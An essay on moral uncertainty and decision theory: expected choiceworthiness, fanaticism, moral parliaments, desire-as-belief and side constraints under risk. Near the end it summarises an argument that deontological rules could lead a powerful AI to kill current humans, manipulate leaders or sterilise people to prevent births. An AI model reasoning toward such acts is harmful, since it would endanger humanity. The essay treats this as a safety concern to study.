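The −600 was stipulated, and the result depends on it. If the act scored −300 on the second view, the total for 100 lives would be 80 − 60, or +20, and she should act. The recommendation changes at −400. It is unclear what would make −600 the right number, because the first view measures everything in lives. On the second view the act is a serious wrong, but there may be no number of lives that equals it.

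Some moral theories are easy to compare. MacAskill and Ord imagine a variant of utilitarianism that counts everyone's well-being except Richard Nixon's. A headache for anyone else is equally bad on this version and the ordinary one. Similarly, Peter Singer's view that well-off people must give much of their income to the poor differs from common-sense morality on that point but not about stealing, so stealing can serve as a common measure. Other theories have no such common measure. Total utilitarianism says to maximise the sum of well-being, average utilitarianism says to maximise the average, and it isn't clear that any exchange rate between them is correct. MacAskill and Ord accept that their rule doesn't apply in such cases.

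One repair is to rescale the theories so that each has the same influence for the same credence. A standard method stretches or shrinks each theory's scores until they have the same variance across the available options. With only two options, this removes all information about the stakes. Whether the act scores −600 or −6 on the second view, rescaling leaves a gap of 2 between acting and refraining on that view, and a gap of 2 the other way on the first. The view with 0.8 credence then always determines the choice. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates the problem with someone split evenly between Singer's view and Dudeism, a mock religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that teaches people to take it easy. Her choices are matters of life and death on Singer's view, and hardly anything is important according to Dudeism, but rescaling gives the two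 equal weight.

*There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) takes the objection further. It presents impossibility results showing that the quantity is undefined, using only minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. It also concludes that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must give pathological results in some cases. If so, the problem isn't specific to weighted sums.

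### Small credences in extreme views

Fanaticism can also return through credences about right and wrong, because moral views can raise the stakes without limit. MacAskill and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that slightly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which the lie scores +9.9, and gives the other 1% to a view on which lying is never permissible. If that means a score of minus infinity, the lie's expected score is also minus infinity, and Doug must let ten people die because of a view he almost entirely rejects.

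Doug should also give a tiny credence to a view on which it is absolutely wrong to let those people die. Then both of his options have a chance of being infinitely wrong, so the rule can't rank them. The same would be true of practically every choice anyone makes.

MacAskill and Ord mainly answer that ordinary expected utility raises the same problem for anyone who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven, so whatever solves it there should solve it for morality too. They also suggest that an absolute prohibition may provide only a ranking of options, not how much worse one is than another. Doug could then use a voting method instead of a sum, and under the method they favour, he should lie.

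Baker doubts that the usual solutions carry over. Pascal can refuse the mugger because his own utility has an upper limit. But if each additional happy life matters as much as the last under some moral theory, a person with some credence in that theory can't limit its scores just because the limit would suit her, since she would then be considering a different theory. She could instead limit how much she responds to *any* theory's scores, an option Baker takes seriously. But two theories' scores may both exceed the limit. If 100,000 units are at stake under one theory and 10,000 under the other, both now count as about 100, and a credence of 0.51 in the second outweighs a credence of 0.49 in the first.

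She also can't rely on leaving out the views she knows to be false. Pascal may well *know* that the mugger is lying, but it is much harder to know that every high-stakes moral view is false. This is partly because any view has amplified versions, on which the same acts are right but everything matters more. These versions fit the same examples and provide the same explanations as the original, so the ordinary ways of testing a moral theory can't distinguish between them.

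Suppose the person who could save 10,000 lives moves 0.001 of her credence to an amplified version of the condemning view, which scores the act at −10 million. The total is then about 8,000 − 119 − 10,000, or roughly −2,100, so she should refrain after all. But the view that favours acting has amplified versions too, and a small credence in one of those could reverse the answer again. A norm modelled in this way can therefore be too weak or too strong, depending on very small credences that nobody knows how to set.

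### A parliament instead of a sum

In 2021, Toby Newberry and Toby Ord set out an alternative in which a person imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. As Baker describes it, the delegates debate and bargain, and she does what they agree on.

In the example with 100 lives, 80 delegates favour the act and 20 oppose it. On a straight vote the 80 would always win. But the parliament also decides many other things, such as how much she gives to charity. If the 20 care far more about this act than about her donations, they can offer to support the majority on donations in return for its votes here. The 80 may accept if the donations would save more than 100 lives. If the act would save 10,000 lives, they may refuse any offer the 20 can make, so the outcome still depends on the stakes. The delegates may also agree on a milder act that neither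 side ranks first, much as Susan split the drug.

The parliament has clear advantages over the sum. Each delegate has to know which trade-offs are acceptable under their own theory, but nobody has to convert one theory's scores into another's. And a theory with 1% of the credence gets one delegate in a hundred, even if the act is infinitely bad under that theory. But the delegates' agreement depends on the rules of bargaining and on which other decisions are on the agenda. The person has to imagine all of this herself, and if she badly wants to act, she may imagine the delegates agreeing to it too easily.

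This partly supports the commenter. The norm's influence still comes from a credence, which sets the number of delegates. But the bargaining is a way of using credences, and she can't replace it with another credence.

### Caution that counts the same loss twice

If caution is also a matter of belief, it is tempting to be cautious by adjusting the beliefs. Suppose an act has a 0.9 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.1 chance of losing 50, while not acting is worth 0. The expected utility of acting is

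0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 9 − 5 = 4

so the act is worth doing. Someone who finds the possible loss frightening might raise its probability to 0.2 "to be safe":

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 8 − 10 = −2

Now she should refrain. But she has learned nothing new about how likely the loss is. She raised its probability because the loss would be bad, and the −50 already accounted for that.

She can test for this by imagining that the loss is only 5. If she would then go back to 0.1, 0.2 was not her actual credence. The probability of an event doesn't depend on how bad it would be, except when the stakes change what people do. She can legitimately raise the number if she has tended to underestimate such risks, but then she should use the higher number for small losses too.

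She can legitimately build caution into other parts of the calculation. The figure of −50 may leave out something she would mind. If the true figure is −100, acting scores 9 − 10, or −1. Or she may be averse to risk in Buchak's sense. The act guarantees at least −50, with a 0.9 chance of 60 more. If she squares the 0.9, as in the earlier example of a risk function, the act scores −50 + 0.81 × 60, or −1.4. Either adjustment is enough to make her refrain. If she makes both and also raises the probability of the loss to 0.2, the act scores −100 + 0.64 × 110, or about −30, and she would reject almost anything risky on that basis.

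Norms can be double-counted in the same way. The engineer might subtract 3 lives for lost trust, and then subtract more because she gives some credence to the view that break-ins are wrong. If break-ins are wrong on that view because they destroy trust, she has counted the lost trust twice. If they are wrong because the control room isn't hers to enter, she can make both deductions.

MacAskill and Ord use the phrase "double counting" for a similar error about moral theories. Singer's argument implies that people in rich countries must give away a great deal of money. Even those who reject the argument should think it might be right, and giving the money away seems permissible on any view. So MacAskill and Ord's rule for combining credences seems to require giving, which some critics say is too much to ask. MacAskill and Ord reply that demandingness is a reason to have a lower credence in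 Singer's conclusion, and that holding it against the rule as well would count it twice.

They also deny that the rule makes the decision so easy. A person who doubts Singer should give some credence to the view that she ought to spend the money on herself or her friends. They estimate that doing as much good as saving a child's life costs about $3,400, and ask how small a chance of saving a drowning child would still oblige someone to pay that much. They think a one in ten chance would, and are much less sure about one in a hundred. On this rough argument, someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's conclusion should give, someone with less than 1% may keep the money, and someone in between has to do some moral philosophy to decide.

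### Whether valuing could be a kind of believing

So far the commenter has turned many norms into credences, but the calculations have also contained utilities. When Hume's merchant pays a debt, his wish to pay it isn't a belief. The commenter could reply that it is, because perhaps to want something is just to believe that it would be good. Every number in the calculation would then be a credence.

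The philosopher David Lewis argued against the simplest version of this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996). Put desires on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V(A) be how much a rational person desires that A be true. The thesis is that

V(A) = C(A is good)

where C is her credence. Lewis's argument against it takes four steps:

1. If the thesis is true, it holds for any rational person at any time, including after she learns something.
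2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she values A. To ask how good A would be is already to suppose that A is true.
3. Suppose she learns A. Her desire for A stays the same, so by the thesis her credence that A is good stays the same too. This means that C(A is good | A) = C(A is good), or in other words that the truth of A and the goodness of A are independent.
4. They must therefore remain independent whatever else she learns.

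The last step is where the thesis fails. Let A be the claim that the operators are opening the gates, and suppose she starts out with no idea whether it is true or whether it would be good. A reliable colleague then tells her, "Either they're opening the gates, or it would be a good thing if they did." She can rule out one of the four cases, and by Bayes' rule the other three share its probability:

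| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first, her credence that A is good is 1/2, both unconditionally and given that A is true. Afterwards, it is 2/3 unconditionally but still 1/2 given A, so whether A is good is no longer independent of whether A is true. She cannot keep both Bayes' rule and the thesis, and Lewis thought it obvious that she should give up the thesis.

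### Replies to Lewis

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, answers that nobody needed the simple thesis in the first place. He thinks that a rational person desires a thing as much as she *expects* it to be good. If the possible levels of goodness are g₁, g₂ and so on, then

V(A) = g₁ × C(the world is good to degree g₁ | A) + g₂ × C(the world is good to degree g₂ | A) + …

For example, if opening the gates is equally likely to lead to a world of goodness 10 or a world of goodness 4, she should desire it to degree 7. The credences in this formula are conditional on A from the start, so learning "A or A is good" doesn't change them. In the table, the credence given A was 1/2 before and after. Broome holds that followers of Hume and their opponents can both accept this. They disagree only about what makes a world good, in particular about whether people's desires do.

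As Williams (2010) notes in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Broome's version gives something up, because the beliefs it matches with desires are about how good whole worlds are. It is natural to want to say that the belief "giving this money to charity is good" can move someone by itself. Broome's version may also be untenable, because Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

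Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, defends the simple thesis by rejecting the table, which treats "A is good" as a separate fact that could be true or false alongside A. Campbell argues that if the thesis is true, a person's credence in "A is good" must equal her credence that something good happens *given A*. Suppose the four cases instead combine A with "something good happens", and she learns that at least one of the two is true. Her credence that something good happens rises to 2/3. But her credence that A is good is the conditional one, so it stays at 1/2 and is always equal to her desire.

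Campbell anticipates a reply based on Lewis's earlier work, which purports to show that no single claim can have a credence that always matches a conditional credence in this way. If so, there may be no claim "A is good" of the kind the thesis needs. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that the earlier results are disputed.

*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) lets the claim's content depend on the person instead of tying the claim to a conditional credence. Some theories of ethics deny Lewis's assumption that "A is good" makes the same claim before and after the colleague speaks. If "good" means "I approve of it", the claim depends on the speaker's attitudes. If "right" means "does the most good that can be expected, given what I believe", the claim depends on her credences. The claim can then change when her credences do, and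 its probability can still match her desire.

Lewis thought this was too easy a victory, because someone can always find some claim with the right probability, and that claim need not be about what is objectively good. Another worry is that if the engineer's "it's good" reports her approval and a colleague's "it isn't" reports his disapproval, both can be telling the truth, so they may not be disagreeing. Hájek and Pettit reply that the two might still have something to argue about if they assume that their minds work alike and that a difference between them means someone has made a mistake.

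This reply creates a problem for the commenter. Suppose the engineer believes that breaking in is right, in the sense that it does the most expected good by her own judgement. That belief just restates the result of her calculation, so if she adds it as a further reason to break in, she counts the same considerations twice.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, save the thesis by separating facts from values. They list three claims that can't all be true: that desire for a thing always equals the belief that it is desirable, that learning a thing is true never changes the desire for it, and that the truth of a thing is sometimes correlated with its being desirable. Hume's followers give up the first claim. Someone who wants to keep the first can give up the third, by treating credences about facts and credences about values as independent, so that learning facts never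 changes credences about values. The colleague's remark mixed facts with values, so on this approach we would expect it to upset the balance between desire and belief.

Independence sounds wrong for ordinary claims, since whether it would be good to open the gates obviously depends on how many people live downstream. It is more plausible for complete descriptions of how things might go, which already include every death and every saved house. Bradley and List consider this the least objectionable form of the thesis. It separates beliefs about value from beliefs about facts, so learning more about dams can't change what someone believes about value.

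The second claim on their list is also the second step of Lewis's argument. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) argues against it. On a common reading of the decision theory Lewis used, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day won't be very excited to hear it, and once she is certain, it isn't news at all. So learning A does change V(A), and Lewis's argument fails.

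But they think the simple thesis is false anyway. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. One is nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, with a credence of perhaps 0.95, so by the thesis one should want to save her to degree 0.95. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so the thesis would require a credence of 1.9 that saving both is good, but no credence can be above 1. If there were six friends in the water, and saving all of them were six times as desirable as saving one, one could be at most about 17% sure that saving any one of them was good. Unlike a view such as Broome's, the thesis doesn't account for *how* good something is.

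Bradley and Stefánsson therefore accept a version of Broome's view. They show that it follows from the standard theory once the theory includes claims about levels of goodness. But it stays true when someone learns new things only if the content of those claims can shift, roughly as Hájek and Pettit suggested. Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this makes goodness subjective. The ranking of worlds from best to worst can stay fixed while the numbers that represent it change, as a thermometer's reading changes if someone moves the zero.

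Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that the thesis may survive under a different decision theory, in which desire follows what an act would *cause* instead of what it is evidence for. Williams doubts that this is an easy fix, because he can rebuild the argument for several standard versions of causal decision theory. He prefers to question whether a person could learn every claim by itself, for example whether anyone could learn "A or A is good", and nothing else, without rethinking what is good. The case of Ann and Bob is a problem for the causal version too, since saving both would still have about twice the value of saving one.

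### What is left of the commenter's view

Lewis's argument rules out at most the simplest way of equating valuing with believing, and the Ann and Bob case is a better reason to reject it. Something like Broome's version looks defensible, although given Nissan-Rozen's result, its defenders must give up some other condition that seemed reasonable. If such a version holds, every utility in the engineer's calculation can have a matching set of credences about how good things would be.

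But the commenter needs more than a match between desires and beliefs. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that the thesis describes a rational person's desires and beliefs when they are in order. It is not a claim that desires *are* beliefs, or that a belief can move someone who lacks the desire. A follower of Hume can accept that desires and beliefs should always match and still insist that they are distinct. The engineer's reluctance to drown farmers may come with a belief that drowning them is bad, and either the reluctance or the belief could be the reason she stays at home.

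The decision rule is even harder to turn into a belief, although she can have beliefs about it. Baker imagines someone with a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate moral theory and 0.00001 in an extreme one. Under the moderate theory, one option scores 10 and the other 5. Under the extreme theory, they score 5 and 1,000,000. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the second option, because its expected score is about 15 and the first option's is about 10. A cautious rule that puts an upper limit of 100 on what any score can contribute means choosing the first, because the expected scores are then about 9.97 and 5.

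Suppose she is undecided between the two rules and gives each a credence of 0.5. If she averages their scores, the first option gets about 9.99 and the second gets 10, so the extreme theory narrowly wins. But averaging is also a decision rule, and it is nearly the same as one of the two she was undecided between. If she is unsure about averaging too, she can add a credence for it, but she will need another rule to combine that credence with the rest. At some point she has to use a rule without first weighting it by her credence in it, so the caution in a cautious rule can't be reduced to one more credence.

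## Modelling norms as limits on the options

Like the decision rule, the list of options can hold someone back without being a belief. If breaking in is not on the engineer's list, no belief about the dam can make it her best choice, because the rule compares only the options on the list.

### Side constraints

Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, explains it with a case in which someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. If your only goal is to minimise rights violations, you should kill the one. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. On his view, rights are side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations. A side constraint therefore differs from even a very strong dislike of killing,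 because someone with that dislike would still prefer one killing to two.

Suppose the engineer accepts a norm against breaking in. She could give plans that involve breaking in a penalty, even one as large as 1,000 lives, or she could rule those plans out. The table compares these methods for a town of 1,000 people and a city of 10,000. As before, her credence in a collapse is 0.5, the released water would kill 4 people, and if she rings the operators there is a 60% chance that they will release the water safely. Each score is the negative of the expected deaths, minus any expected penalty for breaking in.

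| Option | Town, break-in costs 1,000 | City, break-in costs 1,000 | City, break-in removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −500 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Ring, and do no more | −200 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Ring, then break in if the operators refuse | −401.6 | −401.6 | Not an option |
| Break in now | −1,004 | −1,004 | Not an option |

Under both methods, she should only ring if the dam threatens the town. In the city, the penalty is no longer high enough to stop her, so she should break in if the operators refuse. She switches at 2,008 people, and a higher penalty would only raise that threshold. Removing the break-in from her options prevents it for a city of any size, even if she is certain that the dam will fail. But she then accepts 2,000 expected deaths when another plan would have led to 1.6.

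The methods also give different results when every option breaks some norm. If she has promised never to ring the operators and sworn to protect the city, a penalty for each breach still leaves her with a best option, but ruling out every breach leaves her with none. Another difference appears when breaking a norm now would prevent her from breaking it more often later. Suppose that breaking in tonight would stop her from breaking in twice next year. That is a reason to break in tonight if each break-in is penalised, but not if breaking in is ruled out.

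### Exclusionary reasons and acceptance

Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), described exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, Ann has to decide about an investment by midnight, after a long, tiring day. She turns it down because she doesn't trust her judgment that night, not because she thinks the investment is bad. Raz thought that orders and promises often work the same way. A soldier given an order is not supposed to weigh it against his own view of the merits.

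The effect of an exclusionary reason depends on what it excludes. Suppose the engineer's employer forbids staff to act on their own readings of the instruments. She can keep her credence of 0.5 but must decide as if she hadn't looked, using a 0.1 chance of collapse, the rate for dams on such a night. Doing nothing would then lead to 100 expected deaths in the town case and opening the gates to 4, so the rule wouldn't stop her from breaking in. A rule that made the town's safety entirely the operators' business would stop her, because it would exclude the town's safety from her decision, and her remaining reasons (the law, her job and the people on the farms) all count against breaking in.

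The commenter in the 2020 exchange could correctly point out that Ann believes she is tired, and that this is a belief about her own reliability. But if the belief only made her less confident in her estimate, she would still accept a good enough offer. As an exclusionary reason, it stops her from acting on the estimate, however good the offer looks.

In 1992, L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman each separated believing a claim from accepting it. For Cohen, believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose what to accept, but usually not what to believe. For the purposes of a trial, a defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Bratman stressed that acceptance can vary with the context. Someone planning a building may take it for granted that costs will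 be at the top of the estimated range, though she wouldn't bet on it in another context.

We can more accurately describe the person who raised the probability of a loss from 0.1 to 0.2 "to be safe" by saying that she accepts 0.2 for planning but still believes 0.1. Even under this description, she may still count the loss twice.

The engineer could likewise accept that the dam is safe unless the operators say otherwise, and act on this while her credence in a collapse stays at 0.5. She would probably justify this by citing beliefs, such as that a dam is safer when one group controls the gates, so the commenter has a fair point about how people justify such limits. But once she has adopted a limit, it isn't one of the credences she uses to calculate expected value.

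### Whether a constraint is only an unusual utility

The commenter has another reply, which philosophers call "consequentializing". *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) describes the method, which is to treat whatever a moral theory considers relevant to whether an act is right as relevant to how good the act's outcome is. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise makes any outcome that contains it worse. For an absolute prohibition, James Dreier suggests giving the violation a negative weight that takes priority over everything else.

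A simple version of this fails in Nozick's kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case in which Abe can keep Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so Abe should apparently break his. The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so an outcome in which he breaks one ranks lower *for him* than one in which Bert and Carl break theirs. Similarly, the engineer can rank every outcome in which she breaks in below every outcome in which she doesn't, which reproduces the last column of the table. A constraint then looks like an ordinary input to the calculation, with an unusual utility.

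Brown denies that the recipe always works. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right acts are those with the highest-ranked outcomes. He proves that a theory fits this definition just when it meets three conditions:

- It permits the same outcomes whoever is choosing.
- It always permits at least one option.
- If it ever permits x while forbidding y, it never permits y when x is available.

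Side constraints break the first condition. If one of us must violate a right, each of us should choose the world in which the other does it. Giving each person a separate ranking allows for this, but Brown replies that there is then no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. That is a problem for a certain definition of consequentialism, but it matters much less to the commenter, who needs utilities only for the engineer.

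A theory that allows real moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, breaks the second condition. A transitive ranking of a finite list always has something at the top, so at least one option is permitted. Dreier answers that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a ranking that runs in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each option has another above it. But this gives up transitivity, which the standard argument for maximising expected utility requires.

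Brown's example for the third condition is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. Someone who can produce 80, 100 or 120 units may choose 100 or 120, but not 80. If she can produce 60, 80 or 100, she may choose 80 or 100. No fixed ranking allows both results, because 100 would have to rank above 80 in the first case and level with it in the second.

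Many everyday norms have this feature. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that people care about whether taking a biscuit would be polite, and that politeness isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. It may depend on whether there are others on the plate. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, allow for this by representing a moral theory in terms of which properties matter in each context and how they matter. The properties can belong to the option itself or to the context in which someone chooses it.

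The commenter can use this idea by treating "taking the last biscuit" and "taking one of several biscuits" as different outcomes with different utilities, which restores a consistent ranking. But as with regret in Allais's lotteries, the more freely we redescribe the outcomes, the less we learn about what a norm is from the model's fit with people's choices.

### Representing a choice and explaining it

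Even when two moral theories agree about which acts are right, they can disagree about why. Dietrich and List call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content". *Deontology for Consequentialists*, a LessWrong post, compares it to a claim in biology. Suppose that all and only animals with spines have kidneys. Someone could then identify every animal with kidneys by looking for spines, but a rabbit doesn't count as having kidneys *because* it has a spine. In the same way, a ranking of outcomes can identify every lie as wrong without explaining why lying is wrong.

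An agent's reason for avoiding an act matters when circumstances or beliefs change. Suppose two engineers never break in, one because she thinks the operators have authority over the gates, and the other because she gives break-ins a very low utility. If the government transfers that authority to engineers, the first loses her reason for staying out, but the second keeps hers unless her utility depended on who had the authority. Before the transfer, an observer could describe both engineers with the same utilities.

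Philosophers disagree about whether an outcome's badness explains an act's wrongness or the other way round. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong, so the badness can't explain the wrongness. Portmore argues for the opposite order because he thinks reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another. The recipe alone can't settle this substantive dispute.

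Utilitarianism can also be translated into Kantian terms. A Kantian who thinks right acts are those that respect humanity could add that an act respects humanity just when it maximises happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this "Kantianizes" utilitarianism, but it doesn't make utilitarians Kantians. Being able to write a constraint as a utility is equally weak evidence that the constraint was really a utility. Dreier thinks the two descriptions are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so there is nothing to disagree about. If he is right, the commenter may describe every norm as an input to the calculation, but has no grounds for saying that people who describe norms as constraints are wrong.

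A less ambitious use of the recipe avoids this argument. In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of several non-consequentialist theories, though not every version. They add that a model can give the right answers without capturing anyone's motivation. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own theory purely as a tool, because utilities let him apply it to choices where the facts are uncertain.

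### Constraints under risk

Such a tool would be useful because constraints are hardest to apply under uncertainty. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar complains that deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, have no systematic account of how to act when in doubt.

The simplest account, which forbids any act with a chance of killing an innocent person, would forbid driving a friend to the airport, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out. Forbidding only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person would be no better, because hardly anything is certain and the rule would almost never apply.

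One compromise is a threshold rule, which permits an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below, say, 5%. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, devised a case that causes trouble for any rule of this kind. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. The skiers may be trying to murder these people, in which case you ought to shoot them, or they may have no idea what they are doing, in which case your moral theory absolutely forbids killing them.

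Say that each skier has an independent 3% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

1 − 0.97² = 0.0591

or about 5.9%, so you may not shoot both. You may do each of two things but not the pair. The obvious way out is to assess each shot separately. But if the skiers happen to line up, you could kill both with one bullet. That would be a single act with a 5.9% risk, so the rule would forbid it while allowing the same two deaths with two bullets. Assessing acts separately also places no limit on the total. After a hundred separate acts at 3% each, the chance of having killed at least one innocent person is about 95%.

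Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each possible victim. Neither skier faces more than a 3% risk of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both, regardless of the number of bullets. This deals with the original case, but Jackson and Smith, as well as Michael Huemer, replied that the problem returns when several acts threaten the same person. Huemer also objected that the rule permits exposing many people to a risk just below the threshold but forbids exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a 5% threshold, you could expose 1,000 people to a 4.9% chance of death, with 49 expected deaths, but could not expose one person to a 5.1% chance.

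Any threshold also seems arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive one from stochastic dominance, the principle that made some long shots better than sure gains. His example is a man with tickets to a big game who vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If he promised, painting fulfils an absolute duty and going to the game violates one, so Tarsney assigns them values of plus and minus infinity. If he didn't promise, painting is worth 5 to him and the game is worth 20.

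Let p be his credence that he promised. Painting has probability p of being worth at least 20, and the game has probability 1 − p of being worth that much. For every other value, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach it, whatever p is. So painting stochastically dominates the game exactly when p is at least 0.5, and then he ought to paint. The threshold follows from the structure of the problem, so nobody has to choose it. But it is a very weak protection against killing, because dominance alone doesn't rule out an act that is 49% likely to be a murder. Tarsney also admits that his answer to the problem of the skiers is intuitively imperfect.

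Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach (2019) put the constraint back into the calculation. They let the value of saving lives level off, and make the disutility of killing an innocent person larger than that upper limit. For example, saving lives might be worth at most 100, however many there are, while killing an innocent person scores −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then always wrong, but one with a risk of up to 10% may be acceptable if enough lives are at stake. This permits driving, despite its small risk of killing someone, and still gives a constraint that no number of lives can outweigh.

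With the skiers, each shot has an expected cost of 0.03 × 1,000, or 30. One bullet or two makes no difference to the total of 60. But the levelling-off has a strange effect. Suppose that saving ten people is worth 39 and saving twenty is worth 63:

Shoot one skier: 39 − 30 = 9

Shoot both: 63 − 60 = 3

The best choice is to shoot one skier and allow the other avalanche to kill ten people, although the two cases are exactly alike. A higher limit would avoid this result in this case, but the disvalue assigned to killing must then rise too, and the problem may return with a larger group of skiers. These are familiar drawbacks of bounded utility.

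Some deontologists have a more basic objection to using expected utility at all. They may think that a stranger who is recklessly endangered, but by luck not hurt, has still been wronged. On that view, the outcome is worse than it would have been if the act had been safe. In the standard theory, though, the utility of an outcome can't depend on how likely the other outcomes were. Someone could add "after a reckless act" to the description of the outcome, but this is the same redescription that made utilities fit the biscuit example.

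Still, Lazar and Lee-Stronach's approach seems the most usable of these, since it can weigh a small risk of killing against a large benefit while forbidding acts that are certain to kill. This gives the commenter's view some support. When the engineer isn't sure whether an act would break a constraint, treating the constraint as a utility lets her answer questions she couldn't answer by ruling out options.

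### The beliefs that a constraint still needs

The engineer needs beliefs to apply a constraint, however she models it. If she accepts a rule against killing, she has to judge whether opening the gates would kill anyone. In other cases, a person has to judge whether an attacker knows what he is doing, exactly what she promised years ago, or whether her own motive is to deceive. Even someone who knows the facts may not know whether a constraint applies. In another of Tarsney's examples, the man agreed by text message to paint the house while he was in hospital on strong painkillers. He remembers all of this and still doesn't know whether his reply was a binding promise.

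A constraint reduces the number of beliefs that can lead to disaster. If breaking in isn't one of her options, the engineer will stay out even if she overestimates the number of lives at stake a hundredfold. But if she wrongly believes that the farms are empty, a rule against killing won't stop her from opening the gates. Someone gripped by a striking belief may also come to see the people in her way as aggressors, whom her rule allows her to fight.

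A rule against entering the control room without permission is harder to get around, because she can hardly be mistaken about whether anyone has given her permission. But it also keeps her out when the room is on fire and she has the only extinguisher. Rules that are easy to apply tend to forbid some acts that are plainly fine, and adding exceptions for those acts brings back the need for judgement.

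### When the rules themselves recommend harm

A constraint protects people only if it forbids the acts that would harm them. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that respectable versions of deontology, or rule-based morality, can recommend catastrophic acts and so would not make a powerful AI system safe. Giving AI systems moral rules is a popular idea for keeping them from harming people, and deontology looks well suited to it because many of its rules are about avoiding harm.

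His main example is the common view that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting, which is why it seems wrong to kill one person to save another. But creating a person causes all the pains of that person's life as well as the pleasures. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and an ordinary life contains 100 units of good and 20 of bad. Creating that life then scores 100 − (10 × 20) = −100, which implies that having children is wrong even when their lives would be well worth living. A system that followed this rule might conclude that humanity should come to an end.

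The main reply is that deontological rules apply to each agent's own actions. A system with a rule against creating people should avoid creating them itself, but the rule does not justify killing humans to stop them from having children. D'Alessandro accepts that this blocks the most direct route to disaster and describes two others.

A side constraint of Nozick's kind removes killing from the system's options, whatever the system expects to do later. The system might expect people to use it to settle other planets, so that it would help create 10²³ new people or more. If it aims to minimise its own violations over time, killing the roughly 10¹⁰ people now alive could look like much the lesser wrong. Several philosophers do defend the view that a person may, or even must, violate a few rights now to keep herself from violating more later. This view treats violations as a total to minimise,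 as does the engineer who breaks in tonight to avoid breaking in twice next year.

D'Alessandro's other route involves no killing. A system may also prefer that other people follow the rules, and try to bring this about by permissible means. It might persuade a small number of leaders that having children is wrong. Depending on how it understood harm, it might even think that painless mass sterilisation was allowed. A side constraint against killing doesn't prevent either. The system could simply refuse to help with anything that creates people, but D'Alessandro thinks its designers would then probably replace it.

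D'Alessandro argues that adding a few strict safety rules, such as "never kill people", brings back all the difficulties about risk. For instance, rules with a threshold give no guidance when every option is above it, yet a system that has to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction must be able to tell which is worse.

Most people who found that their favourite moral theory recommended extinction would take this as strong evidence against that version of the theory. Doing so is often a person's best protection against a bad rule, because it lowers her credence in the rule. D'Alessandro worries that an AI system might not do the same. He doesn't claim that every set of moral rules is dangerous, or that people who hold these theories want humanity to end.

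## Choosing a policy instead of a single act

The engineer can also ask what would happen if everyone who reached her conclusion acted on it. She would then be judging a policy, a general way of choosing, by its results in all the cases it covers. Whether she may break in tonight would depend on whether the best policy allows it.

Suppose 100 people are each sure that breaking some norm would do good. Ten are right, and each of them would do 50 units of good. The other 90 are wrong, and each would do 20 units of harm. The policy "act when sure" gives

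10 × 50 − 90 × 20 = 500 − 1,800 = −1,300

and the policy "abstain" gives 0. Acting when sure would be the better policy only if at least 29 of the 100 were right.

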